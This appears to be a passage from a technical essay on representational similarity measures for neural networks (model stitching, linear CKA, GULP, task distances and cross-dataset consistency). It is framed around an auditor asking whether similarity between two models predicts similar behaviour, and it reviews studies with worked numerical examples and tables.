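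If the word means that a head outputs the true probabilities given its representation, the example fails the test because S would not stitch into D's head. That head would put all of the remaining 0.2 on breeds of the other species and none on the confusions that S makes.

The theorem still fails under this stricter reading. Suppose every vector in two other models narrows the breed to two candidates, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The candidates belong to the same species for nine photographs in ten in the first model, but for only one in ten in the second. Both heads output the true probabilities and have a loss of 0.50 nats. Every pair of candidates that occurs in one model also occurs in the other, so a map can always send a vector to one with the same candidates, and stitching is perfect in both directions. But the first model gets the species wrong for 2 per cent of photographs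 and the second for 18 per cent.

The proof fails at the step from the finer task to the coarser one. It treats the coarser loss as a function of the finer prediction and concludes that two models with equal average losses on breed must have equal average losses on species. But the average loss on breed is the same whether a misclassified spaniel was called a terrier or a cat. The theorem for unlimited predictors avoids this problem because its definition of a match requires equal probabilities on every input.

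An auditor can avoid it in the same way, by comparing the two models' probabilities for each input. Suppose the absolute differences between the models' breed probabilities for a photograph add up to at most 0.1. If both models compute species probabilities by adding up breed probabilities, their species probabilities also differ by at most 0.1 in total. This is the most favourable case of the distance bound from the start of the section. Both models use addition as g, so r is zero, and L is 1 when distance is the sum of absolute differences.

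### How linear CKA hides small directions

Auditors who compare internal activations often have only a summary score, and a high score can conceal a complete mismatch. Suppose models E and F each have two features. They share a feature with a variance of 100. Each also has a feature of its own with a variance of 1, and these two smaller features are independent of each other and of the shared one. In the formula for linear CKA, only the shared feature contributes to the numerator:

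$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{100^2+1^2}}=\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}001}\approx 0.9999.$$

No head of any kind can recover E's smaller feature from F. If task B is to predict whether that feature is positive, a head on E can be right every time, while a head on F can do no better than guessing.

Linear CKA squares the variances, so a feature with a hundredth of another's variance has a ten-thousandth of its influence on the score. The score can therefore stay high even when the models differ in many small features. If E and F each had 1,000 independent features of variance 1 instead of a single such feature, those features would make up 91 per cent of each model's total variance. CKA would still be 10,000/11,000, or 0.91. Regression would reveal the mismatch, because either model would explain only 9 per cent of the variance in the other. But in the original two-feature example,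 regression explains 99 per cent and is almost as misleading as CKA.

A feature's variance need not reflect its importance, because a head can multiply a small feature by a large weight. The distance bound accounts for this through L, but CKA has no such term because it doesn't depend on the head.

### Average tasks and the worst task

Harvey and colleagues interpret linear CKA using a penalty on large readout weights, which explains the result for E and F. With this penalty, a readout recovers each feature in proportion to its variance, so it recovers the shared feature 100 times as strongly as the smaller one. The shared feature therefore dominates the average agreement over random targets. The interpretation also requires these targets to be uncorrelated from one input to the next. Targets in real tasks seldom are, since similar messages tend to have the same answer.

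The same framework gives the best and worst agreement over all targets of unit length. If K_E and K_F are the matrices that turn a target into each model's readout of it, these are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of

$$\tfrac12\,(K_EK_F+K_FK_E).$$

With the weight penalty set to 1, the agreement between E and F ranges from a worst case of 0, for a target equal to one of the smaller features, to a best case of 10,000, for a target equal to the shared feature. But the worst agreement is never above zero for any pair of models, because both models' features are centred and so give a readout of zero for a constant target. A low value may therefore mean only that the target cannot be decoded from either model, so the difference between the readouts is more useful than their agreement.

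For that difference, Harvey and colleagues prove bounds in both directions. Let P be the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations, and let D² be the squared difference between their best readouts, summed over the inputs and averaged over random targets. When both kernel matrices have a trace of 1,

$$\frac{P^4}{R_\Delta}\le D^2\le\frac{4P^2-P^4}{R_\Delta}.$$

R_Δ is the participation ratio of the difference between the kernels, which is roughly the number of directions over which that difference spreads. R_Δ is at least 2 under this normalisation, so if the Procrustes distance is 0.1, D² is at most 0.02.

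Conversely, a small D² implies a small P only if R_Δ is low. If each model spreads its variance evenly over 200 directions and the models share none of them, R_Δ is 400 and D² is only 0.01, although P has its maximum value of √2. The average difference is small because the readouts themselves are small. Linear CKA, which corrects for their size, would be zero.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, study how accurately one can estimate an average of this kind from limited data. Their measure is the unnormalised counterpart of CKA. They show that its square has an unbiased estimator, whereas neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has one. If there are M inputs and the researcher samples N₁ and N₂ neurons from the two systems, the variance of the estimate is at most a constant times

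$$\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon+\epsilon^2,\qquad \epsilon=\frac1M+\frac1{N_1}+\frac1{N_2}.$$

The rate does not worsen as the inputs become more complex, so the estimate can be accurate for photographs as well as for simple stimuli. But a more accurate estimate does not make small features more prominent, because they contribute little to the true distance. For E and F, the true squared distance is only 0.02 per cent of the squared size of either kernel.

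A guarantee for the worst task has to come from a different kind of measure. Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, define the distance between two representations φ and ψ as the largest gap between their best linear predictions over a whole class of tasks:

$$d_\lambda(\varphi,\psi)=\sup_{\mathbb E[\eta(X)^2]\le1}\Big(\mathbb E\big[(\beta_\lambda^{\top}\varphi(X)-\gamma_\lambda^{\top}\psi(X))^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}.$$

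The target η may be any function of the input whose average square is at most 1. The vectors β_λ and γ_λ are the weights of the two ridge regressions, which are linear regressions that penalise large weights with strength λ. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that, for any positive λ, the distance is zero only if a rotation or reflection turns one representation into the other.

They also give a formula that makes the distance easy to compute. Its proof chooses the worst task separately for each input before averaging, so the formula gives an upper bound that can exceed the true worst case. Harvey and colleagues interpret the same number as an average over random targets, where its square is the average squared difference between the readouts, summed over all the inputs in the sample. With 10,000 inputs, the mean squared difference per input for a random target is 10,000 times smaller than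 the bound for the worst target.

Once models E and F are each scaled to a total variance of 1, as the definition requires, their predictions typically differ by the following amounts.

| Penalty λ | Random target, 10,000 inputs | Worst target | GULP formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.99 | 1.40 |

With a penalty of 0.01, the models look almost identical on a random target, yet their predictions differ by 0.50 on a target equal to E's smaller feature. The guarantee also depends heavily on λ. With a penalty of 1, even the worst difference is only 0.014, but this is because the penalty keeps both readouts from relying much on a small feature. If the target model's actual head gives that feature a large weight, the 0.014 figure does not apply to it.

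Lowering λ covers more heads but makes the distance harder to estimate. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that with n inputs the error in the squared distance is at most of order 1/(λ³√n), ignoring logarithmic terms. At λ = 0.01 the factor 1/λ³ is a million, so the guarantee would need an impractical number of inputs, although in practice they found that 10,000 images gave good convergence for networks trained on ImageNet photographs. The distance also takes the worst case over tasks but only an average over inputs. This matters for rare behaviour, because a distance of 0.01 allows the predictions to differ by 1 on one input in 10,000.

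Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested GULP on 37 ImageNet networks. They gave 5,000 images random numerical labels, fitted a ridge regression to each network's representation, and compared the predictions on 3,000 further images. GULP ranked the differences between pairs of networks better than CKA did, as long as its λ matched the one used in the regressions. Because the labels were random, this tests the average-case reading more than the worst-case one. In preliminary experiments with logistic regression, the usual linear method for classification, GULP failed to predict the differences. This is a serious limitation because auditors usually care about classification.

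*Uniform Kernel Prober* (Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur, 2025) extends the approach to some nonlinear heads. It replaces linear ridge regression with kernel ridge regression, which can fit curved relationships by comparing inputs through a chosen similarity function, the kernel. The resulting distance again covers every target whose average square is at most 1. It is zero only if the kernel gives the same similarity in both models to every pair of inputs, except pairs that occur with probability zero. An auditor could estimate the distance from n unlabelled inputs, with an error of order 1/√n, so she would not need any answers for task B. She would still have to choose the kernel and the penalty before measuring anything, and the distance does not show whether the target model's own head belongs to the family she has chosen.

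## Is the one-way pattern found in trained networks, and can its direction be predicted?

The theorems about finer and coarser tasks assume exact matches and the best possible heads. Trained networks have neither, so only experiments can show whether they follow the same pattern.

### Stitching 58 vision models

Almudévar and Ortega tested 58 image classifiers with 14 architectures, of which five were multilayer perceptrons, which connect every neuron in a layer to every neuron in the next, and nine were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The networks classified images from six collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs. Within each collection, Almudévar and Ortega trained stitching maps between the main layers of every two networks of the same type, which gave 12,459 comparisons. About a quarter of these are between layers of a single network,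 and the total includes each pair of different layers twice, once in each direction.

For some pairs, stitching worked much better in one direction than the other. The distribution of differences between the two accuracy ratios had heavy tails, though it peaked at zero, where stitching works equally well both ways. Almudévar and Ortega attribute the peak to neighbouring layers with nearly identical features. They plot the distribution but don't give a standard deviation or the share of pairs with a large gap.

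They attribute the gaps to information that networks discard between layers, but the limits of the maps may be another cause. When an early layer is stitched into the head of a late one, the map has to do the work of all the layers in between. A linear map can't do that, even if the early layer contains all the information in the late one. The experiment still confirms that one successful stitch is not enough, but a failed stitch doesn't show which layer holds less information.

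The most direct test of the one-way pattern used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, which are grouped into 20 superclasses. Roses and tulips, for example, are both in the flower superclass. Almudévar and Ortega used the same encoders for two tasks, classifying images by class and by superclass, and measured the functional similarity of each pair of layers on each task by the accuracy ratio. Similarity was consistently at least as high on the superclasses as on the classes. They report rare exceptions among pairs with high scores and attribute them to noise in training, because a tiny change in accuracy can reverse the order when both ratios are close to 1.

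Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Suppose a network alone gets 60 per cent of classes and 70 per cent of superclasses right, and a stitching map transmits nothing. The hybrid then performs at chance, with 1 per cent accuracy on classes and 5 per cent on superclasses. Dividing by the network's own accuracy gives ratios of about 0.02 and 0.07, so the coarser task scores higher even though the stitch has failed. The exceptions may be more than noise, since the earlier example of models S and D showed that two models can match perfectly on breed and still differ on species. Repeating the stitches with new random seeds would show whether the same pairs break the pattern each time.

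Almudévar and Ortega also checked whether similar representations went with similar function. They fitted rotations, rotations with uniform scaling, and unrestricted linear maps from one layer's vectors to another's. For each kind of map, the probability of an accuracy ratio above 0.95 approached 1 as the share of variance explained approached 1. Many pairs with low representational similarity also had high ratios, as expected if similar representations are sufficient but not necessary for similar function. But the 0.95 threshold is fairly loose. If a network alone is right 80 per cent of the time, a hybrid can pass with just over 76 per cent, and its errors may fall on different images.

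All 58 models were image classifiers trained on labelled examples. Almudévar and Ortega compared perceptrons only with other perceptrons, and convolutional networks only with other convolutional networks. They did not test transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and leave open whether the results extend to them. This evidence therefore does not cover the auditor's two language models.

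### Measuring the distance from one task to another

CIFAR-100 has a class hierarchy, so the direction was known in advance. For other tasks, two labelled inputs can rule out a direction if they have the same answer on the first task and different answers on the second. But many datasets share no inputs, and tasks can be related without being nested. Research on transfer learning, which adapts a network trained on a source task to a target task, offers ways to measure how far apart two tasks are in each direction.

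Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, treat a task as a finite set of labelled inputs. They ask how much one must add to a good model of the first task to get a good model of the second:

$$d_\beta(D_1\to D_2)=\max_{p_1}\min_{p_2}K(p_2\mid p_1).$$

Here K(p₂ | p₁) is the length of the shortest program that produces the model p₂ given the model p₁. Each model must achieve the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, with β as the weight on complexity, and must be the simplest model that does so. Because the distance is a maximum, it is small only if every such model of the first task is a good starting point.

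With enough data, the distance equals the complexity of the simplest model for both tasks together minus that of the simplest model for the first task, apart from a constant. Suppose the simplest model for naming breeds takes 1,000 bits. In the table, adding species takes only 10 more bits, because the model only has to list which breeds are dogs. Reading handwritten digits is unrelated to breeds, so a model for both tasks is as long as the two separate models combined.

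| Second task | Its own length | Length for both tasks | From breed | To breed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 300 bits | 1,010 bits | 10 bits | 710 bits |
| Handwritten digits | 200 bits | 1,200 bits | 200 bits | 1,000 bits |

The distances in the two directions differ by 700 bits for species and 800 for digits, although only species is nested in breed. This gap always equals the difference in complexity between the two tasks. A large gap therefore shows that one task is simpler than the other, but not that the harder task determines the simpler one. A distance close to zero is better evidence of nesting, but a very simple task is close to every other task, including unrelated ones.

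No algorithm can compute K in general, so Achille and colleagues replace it with the information in a network's weights. They measure this by how far a distribution over the trained weights diverges from one fixed before training. In their estimates, moving from CIFAR-100 to a simpler task such as MNIST (handwritten digits) was always easier than the reverse. Subsets of CIFAR-100 were also close to the full dataset.

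Ordinary training may fail to transfer a network between two tasks even when the distance between them is short, because the distance is only a lower bound on the difficulty of transfer. Achille and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained on blurred photographs could not later learn to classify the sharp versions properly, although the two tasks are almost the same.

Gao and Chaudhari (2020), in *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks*, measure the route itself. They pair images from the source task with images from the target task, gradually change one set into the other, and keep training the network as the images and labels change. The distance is the total change in the network's predictions along the shortest such route:

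$$\min_{\Gamma,\,w}\ \mathbb E_x\int_0^1\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p_{w(\tau)}(\cdot\mid x),\,p_{w(\tau+d\tau)}(\cdot\mid x)\big]}.$$

Γ denotes the pairing of images, w(τ) the network's weights at stage τ, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The formula measures changes in predictions rather than in weights, so the distances are comparable across networks of different sizes.

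CIFAR-10 has ten classes of photograph, six of animals and four of vehicles. Gao and Chaudhari found a shorter distance from all ten classes to the six animal classes than in the reverse direction. This is a useful check on the method, but the direction was already obvious because one task is part of the other. They also found a distance of 0.18 from MNIST to CIFAR-10 and 0.06 from CIFAR-10 to MNIST. MNIST contains digits, so neither task is part of the other, and here too the asymmetry reflects how hard the tasks are.

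Gao and Chaudhari describe a strong correlation between their distance and the difficulty of fine-tuning (further training a network on the target task), but their figures give less support than "strong" suggests. With four tasks drawn from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlation statistic was 0.428 (p = 0.13). The statistic has an unusual scale, since the fine-tuning distances scored only 0.61 against themselves. With five subsets of CIFAR-100, the statistic was 0.14 (p = 0.05), compared with 0.36 for fine-tuning against itself.

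A more recent measure looks at which parts of a model a task uses. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Specific Task Similarity for Vision-Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance*, study models that match images with text. Layer conductance estimates how much each block of layers contributes to an output, in this case the length of the vector that represents an image. Averaging over a few unlabelled images gives a profile v for each task. The divergence between a target task t and a source task s is

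$$D(t\to s)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\frac{|v_{t,i}-v_{s,i}|}{|v_{t,i}|},$$

where the weights α give more importance to the blocks that contribute most on the target task.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as a measure of how well the source task covers the parts of the model that the target task needs. But the asymmetry comes partly from dividing by the target's values. With a single block, a source value of 2 and a target value of 1 give a divergence of 1. Swapping the values gives only 0.5, even though the source now falls short of the target.

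The measure helped predict which of 48 models would do best on each of 21 datasets. Yang and colleagues scored the predicted top five from 0 to 1, and their measure reached 0.707, compared with 0.640 for the best version that ignored direction. But within five models examined separately, distances between conductance profiles correlated only weakly with differences in accuracy between tasks, at 0.011 to 0.131. Which tasks were close also differed more between models from different architectural families than between models from the same family. An auditor who finds that two tasks are close in her proxy therefore can't assume that they are equally close in the target model.

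### Why the distance between datasets is a poor guide

Comparing the datasets directly would be simpler than training networks, but it may not predict how well transfer works. Gao and Chaudhari compared the five subsets of CIFAR-100 and found that distances between the images, whether in pixels or in the features of another network, did not track the difficulty of fine-tuning. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025), in *Features are fate*, prove that several standard distances between datasets, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, need not correlate with the success of transfer. In their theory, success depends on how well the features learned on the source task can express the target task.

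Their main example is a deep linear network, which has several layers but can compute only linear functions. The inputs x are random vectors. The source answer is β_s·x and the target answer is β_t·x, each with added noise of variance σ², and θ is the angle between the unit vectors β_s and β_t. Starting from very small weights, the network learns a single feature from the source task, which is the direction β_s. If one then freezes this feature and fits a new head to n examples of the target task, the expected error is

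$$\sin^2\theta+\frac{\sigma^2+\sin^2\theta}{n-2}.$$

More examples shrink the second term, but sin²θ remains because no head can recover the part of the target that lies outside the learned feature. The next table compares this remaining error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two datasets, which is (1 − cos θ)/σ² for inputs with independent coordinates of variance 1. The noise standard deviation σ is 0.2, as in the experiments of Tahir and colleagues.

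| Angle between the tasks | Divergence between datasets (nats) | Error left after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 3.3 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 25 | 1 |
| 180° | 50 | 0 |

At 180° every target answer is the source answer with its sign reversed. The divergence between the datasets is the largest possible in this family, yet transfer is perfect because the new head only has to multiply by −1. At 90° transfer fails completely, even though the divergence is half as large.

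### Easy transfer and implied closeness

Successful transfer from A to B shows that further training can turn a single network that is good at A into one that is good at B. The auditor needs to know that any two networks that are close on A are also close on B, without further training. For example, the earlier models P and Q match on breed, but only P records the background. Training a new head on P to recognise backgrounds would be easy, but that success would show nothing about Q.

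The definition by Achille and colleagues partly avoids this problem because it considers only the simplest of all good models of the source task, which encode nothing the task doesn't need. Real networks encode much more. Gao and Chaudhari found shorter distances between every pair of tasks they tested when they used a larger network. They suggest that large networks learn redundant features, which become useful when the target task is very different. Two models that match on the source task may differ in these features.

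Two networks that are close on one task can also be close on another task to which neither transfers. Two of the linear networks that Tahir and colleagues describe, trained on the same source task, would both keep only the direction β_s. If the target task's direction is at 90° to β_s, the best head for the target task predicts zero in both networks, so they agree on every input although neither can do the task.

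For whole numbers, the answer to either the successor task (n + 1) or the predecessor task (n − 1) determines the answer to the other. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained small transformers on eight integer tasks, including the successor, and then fine-tuned them on 20 examples of the predecessor. These models answered 72 per cent of new predecessor questions correctly, while models that started from random weights answered none correctly. When the researchers left the successor out of the original training, the figure fell from 72 to 17 per cent, though leaving it out also changed how often the models saw the other tasks.

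The related task clearly made transfer easier. But the 72 per cent is an average over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 10.5 percentage points. The models were highly accurate on the successor, but their accuracy on the predecessor still varied, even though the answer to one determines the answer to the other.

### Do models trained on related tasks resemble each other?

In the same study, Meng, Yang and colleagues directly compared models trained separately on permutations, which are orderings of the numbers from 1 to n. They trained three specialist models for each of 16 properties of permutations. Eight pairs of properties had a known mathematical relation. For example, a descent is a place where the next number is smaller, and the recoils of a permutation are the descents of its inverse, which lists the position of each number.

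These relations need not involve nesting. The orderings 3, 1, 4, 2 and 1, 4, 3, 2 both have two descents, but the first has one recoil and the second has two, so the number of descents doesn't determine the number of recoils. By symmetry, the number of recoils doesn't determine the number of descents either.

The researchers used linear CKA to compare the specialists' final-layer representations of 4,096 permutations. The average score was 0.138 for the eight related pairs of properties and 0.090 for the other 112 pairs. When they repeatedly shuffled the property labels at random, only 1.5 per cent of the shuffles produced a difference at least as large. Related tasks therefore led to more similar representations on average, but both scores are low on a scale that runs to 1. CKA is also symmetric, so it cannot show in which direction closeness on one task implies closeness on another.

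A further test linked the similarity to the specific relation between the properties. The researchers gave a permutation to the specialist in descents and its inverse to the specialist in recoils, so that both models had to produce the same answer. For all eight relations, the correct transformation of the input gave a higher CKA than either the original input or a different transformation. The two models had learned partly similar features, but for different inputs. An auditor who gave both models the same inputs would miss some of this similarity, and would have to know how the tasks were related to find it.

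The pattern became unclear when each model learned four properties. With 0, 1, 2 and 4 related pairs between two models' sets of properties, the average CKA was 0.294, 0.275, 0.266 and 0.365, respectively. CKA rose steadily with the number of related pairs in only one of the 12 combinations of property sets and seeds, and it was higher with four related pairs than with none in seven of the 12. Language models learn far more than four tasks, so the result for specialists is weak evidence that a relation between two tasks would show up in a language model's representations.

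## Does similarity measured on one dataset hold on others and track behaviour?

Every similarity score depends on the inputs a researcher chose for the comparison. In the permutation study, two specialist networks looked more alike when each received a different version of the same permutation. The auditor also has to choose inputs, so if two language models get a high similarity score on encyclopedia articles, she needs to know whether they would also get one on requests for help with a crime, and whether models with high scores behave alike.

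### Why similarity might spread as models improve

The most optimistic answer is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that recent foundation models (large models trained on broad data for many uses) are converging on one way of representing the world as they get better at their tasks, largely regardless of how they were trained or whether they process images or text. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, summarise one argument for this hypothesis, that larger models perform more tasks and the sets of tasks different models perform will eventually converge.

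If the hypothesis is right, the auditor could expect any two sufficiently capable models to have similar representations of every kind of input. The refinement lemma described earlier partly supports this, since it implies that two models that serve the same large family of tasks must share many distinctions. But each model may also represent distinctions that none of those tasks require, and the two may weight the shared distinctions very differently.

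Li and colleagues tested the argument by training pairs of image classifiers on the same pictures and varying how much their tasks overlapped. Each picture contained a coloured shape and a digit. At the lowest level of overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the next level, each learned two attributes, one of which they shared. At the highest, both learned colour, shape and digit. They also ran experiments on small language models and on networks that compress and reconstruct images. In nearly all cases, representations were more similar when the tasks overlapped more.

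The picture experiment holds the training data constant, but the labels become finer as the overlap grows. The networks distinguish 8 or 10 classes at the lowest level of overlap, 80 or 100 at the next, and 800 at the highest. Some of the extra similarity could therefore come from the number of classes each network had to learn rather than from the overlap. Comparing two networks that both name only the shape would help separate these explanations.

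Li and colleagues also found that models were more similar when their training data overlapped, and that overlap in both tasks and data had the strongest effect. Developers train many large language models on the same web pages, encyclopedias and books. Two such models may therefore be similar partly because they learned from the same texts, and they might be less similar on inputs unlike those texts.

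### Comparing 64 vision models on 23 datasets

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) asked whether the apparent convergence might come from the datasets researchers commonly use to measure it. They computed linear CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets. Some datasets covered many kinds of object, while others contained only flowers, aircraft, textures or medical images.

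The 64 models form 2,016 pairs, so each dataset produced a list of 2,016 similarity scores. For every pair of datasets, Ciernik and colleagues measured consistency as the Pearson correlation between the two lists. The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so pairs of models that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be relatively similar on another.

A correlation does not depend on the overall level of the scores. If three pairs of models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on one dataset and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on another, the correlation is 1, although every pair is much less alike on the second dataset. Ciernik and colleagues can therefore report a high average correlation and still conclude that the similarities themselves rarely transfer.

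Even relative similarity is only a rough guide for a particular pair. With a correlation of 0.756, knowing a pair's score on one dataset reduces the typical error in predicting its score on another by about 35 per cent, compared with guessing the average. If scores on the second dataset have a standard deviation of 0.2, the typical error is still about 0.13. Pairs with middling scores varied more between datasets than pairs with very high or very low ones, so generalising from a middling score is especially risky for an auditor.

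The consistency of similarities across datasets depended most on how the models were trained. Supervised models learn from labelled images, and image-text models learn to match images with captions. Self-supervised models learn from images alone, for example by reconstructing hidden parts of a picture or matching two views of it. Similarities among self-supervised models were the most consistent, and those between image-text and supervised models were the least. Similarity was highest among image-text models, but it was less consistent than among self-supervised models.

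Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, so the features generalise poorly to datasets without those categories. They also suggest that their choice of layer could explain the result. They usually took self-supervised models' representations from a pooling layer, which may be further from task behaviour than the layers they used for other models. They leave testing this to future work. Model architecture made little difference, and model size made some. The effect of training data is harder to isolate because only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets.

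Similarity scores were most consistent between datasets that each covered many kinds of object. Scores on aircraft photographs and the two medical datasets were inconsistent with those on almost all the others, probably because their images look so different. Ciernik and colleagues tested only vision models, but if language models follow the same pattern, a score from general text will be least informative about specialised material, which is often what an audit is about.

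### How the mix of images changes the score

*Dogs aren't Cars*, whose results won both tracks of a 2026 challenge on representational alignment, identifies a more specific problem with test images that span many categories. CKA reflects both whether two models separate dogs from cars and whether they represent the same individual dogs as similar, but with such images the first dominates the score.

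A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two models each have a feature with the value +3 for dogs and −3 for cars. Each model also has its own feature, with variance 1, that distinguishes images within a category. The two models' within-category features are independent of each other and of the category, so the models share all their information about categories but none about how images differ within them. Only the proportion of dogs changes in this table.

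| Share of dogs among the images | Variance of the category feature | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.00 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 3.24 | 0.91 |
| 99% | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The models are the same in every row, so only the choice of images changes the score. When all the images are of dogs, the category feature is constant, so centring removes it. *Dogs aren’t Cars* runs this test on real networks with only images of dog breeds, and finds disagreements between architectures that did not show up with the broader set of images.

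The same work challenges the idea that models converge because they improve. Under CKA, the lowest-capacity models in its pool were the most closely aligned. It attributes this to small models having too little capacity to develop their own representations, so they learn only the broad categories that any competent classifier must learn. Two weak models can therefore have similar representations because both miss the same details.

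For an auditor, the broad categories might be topics such as cooking, sport and chemistry. Two language models could get a high similarity score on a mixture of topics because both separate chemistry from cooking. That score would be poor evidence that they distinguish harmless chemistry questions from dangerous ones in the same way. A score computed only on chemistry questions would be more informative, though it could still miss small features like those described earlier.

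### When similar models have similar accuracy

Even a similarity score that stayed the same across datasets would be of little use if it did not track behaviour, so Ciernik and colleagues compared each pair of models' CKA score on a dataset with the difference in their accuracy on it.

| Kind of dataset | Link between higher similarity and a smaller accuracy gap |
|---|---|
| Natural images, one domain (such as flowers) | Strong |
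| Structured images (such as textures) | Strong, but with few datasets |
| Natural images, many domains | Varies widely; weak on ImageNet |
| Specialised images (such as medical scans) | Consistently weak |

On ImageNet, many pairs of highly accurate models had dissimilar representations. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that this is because varied photographs contain several clues to the right answer. One network might recognise a boat by its shape, and another by the water around it. Flowers have fewer such clues, so accurate models have to rely on much the same features.

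This finding is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of *Dogs aren't Cars*, in which CKA on varied images mainly reflects shared competence. If that were so, accurate models should get high scores with one another on ImageNet, but many did not. The two studies used different pools of models, which may explain some of the difference. But both show that a score from varied images is hard to interpret without a separate check on images from a single category.

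Even the strong results for flowers are of limited help to the auditor, who wants to infer behaviour on a second task, because they relate similarity on flowers to accuracy on flowers. They also compare only accuracies, and two models with equal accuracy can disagree on many individual answers, as the earlier ten-question example showed. Ciernik and colleagues cite 2022 work on agreement itself, which found that the ranking of pairs of ImageNet classifiers by how often they agree carries over to unfamiliar data. An auditor who can run both models on the first task may therefore learn more by comparing their answers than by comparing their representations.

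### Which measures track behaviour best

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) also tested the measures themselves against behaviour, using the language model BERT and an image classifier. As Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Ding's team altered the networks in ways that either preserved or disrupted their function, and checked whether the measures detected the difference. One alteration was deleting principal components, the main directions in which a representation varies. The 2021 study covered only three families of measure and judged function by task performance alone.

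Bo and colleagues compared more measures and examined individual predictions. They extracted representations of images in 20 datasets from 19 vision models, then trained a new linear head for each model on each dataset. They compared the heads' outputs, which classes they confused, and which images they got right. A measure did well if model pairs with high similarity scores also had heads that behaved alike.

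Averaged over the datasets, the correlation with behaviour was 0.70 for the Procrustes measure, 0.66 for linear CKA and 0.53 for RSA. It was only 0.30 for linear predictivity, a form of the regression measure, and 0.22 for canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions in two representations that correlate best. Bo and colleagues attribute linear predictivity's low correlation to its flexibility, since a trained network can predict even an untrained network's activations well.

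The high correlations may be largely due to the untrained networks in the study. Bo and colleagues included randomly weighted versions of four networks, whose heads behaved differently from those of trained networks. A measure could therefore correlate well with behaviour just by separating trained networks from untrained ones. The measures that best separated the two groups also correlated best with behaviour.

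We can estimate the size of this effect from the reported separation scores, which give the difference, in standard deviations, between the average similarity of two trained networks and that of a trained and an untrained one. The last column below shows the correlation that the split between these two kinds of pairs would produce by itself if a measure tracked no behavioural differences within either group. We assume that 105 pairs contain two trained networks and 60 contain one, that both groups have the same spread, and that behaviour has a separation of 1.68, the score of the weakest behavioural measure.

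| Measure | Separation of trained from untrained | Reported correlation with behaviour | Correlation from the split alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 3.73 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| CCA | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The other behavioural measures separated the groups more strongly, which would raise the figures in the last column. The results are therefore only weak evidence about which measure would best predict differences between two trained models, the kind an auditor would nearly always compare.

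The *ReSi* tests on accuracy and outputs are harder because the trained networks differ only in their random seed, so a measure cannot succeed by detecting a lack of training. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully explore differences this small. An auditor's two models usually differ in much more than their seed, so neither design matches her case exactly.

In 17 of the 20 datasets in the study by Bo and colleagues, the task was to sort images into the same 16 familiar categories, but the images were altered. Some were silhouettes or sketches, and others had noise or false colours. The other three datasets introduced new tasks: naming textures, species of flower and individual faces. The average correlation across all 20 is weak evidence about these new tasks, because a measure could average 0.70 with a correlation of 0.82 on the first 17 datasets and zero on the other three.

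In both groups of datasets, the researchers computed similarity and behaviour on the same dataset and trained a new linear head for each task. The results show which measures reflect what such a head can extract, but not whether similarity on photographs of animals predicts behaviour on faces. In a 2024 study that Bo and colleagues cite, Cloos and others optimised artificial data to match recordings of brain activity. They found that linear predictivity and CKA could be high even when the data did not encode the variables that mattered for the task.

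### Similarity and behaviour in pairs of language models

The most direct evidence on language models comes from *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, in which Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) computed similarity on one kind of text and compared it with behaviour on quite different tasks. They paired 23 openly available models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, with each other and with themselves, giving 276 pairs. They measured linear CKA on encyclopedia text (WikiText), school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions.

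Each score is an average over all pairs of layers, one from each model, so even identical models score below 1. On WikiText, the scores ranged from 0.106 to 0.92. The lowest was between two Gemma 3 models, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, so models from the same family do not necessarily have similar representations.

The pairs of models first played four games that reward cooperation or anticipating the other player. In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner guessed the secret word, once for each letter of the alphabet. The predicted number of correct guesses rose from 9 out of 26 for the least similar pair to 15 for the most similar. More similar pairs also did better in the other three games, whichever of the four sets of text the researchers used to measure similarity.

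These results concern how well two models work together, not whether they behave alike. In three games where each model chose a number or an amount of money, Potter and colleagues tested whether similarity still predicted the outcome after accounting for the gap between the two models' choices. It did in two of the games, and the gap itself was not a significant predictor. In the third, the gap predicted the outcome and similarity did not. An auditor therefore can't treat the success of similar pairs as evidence that similar models make the same choices.

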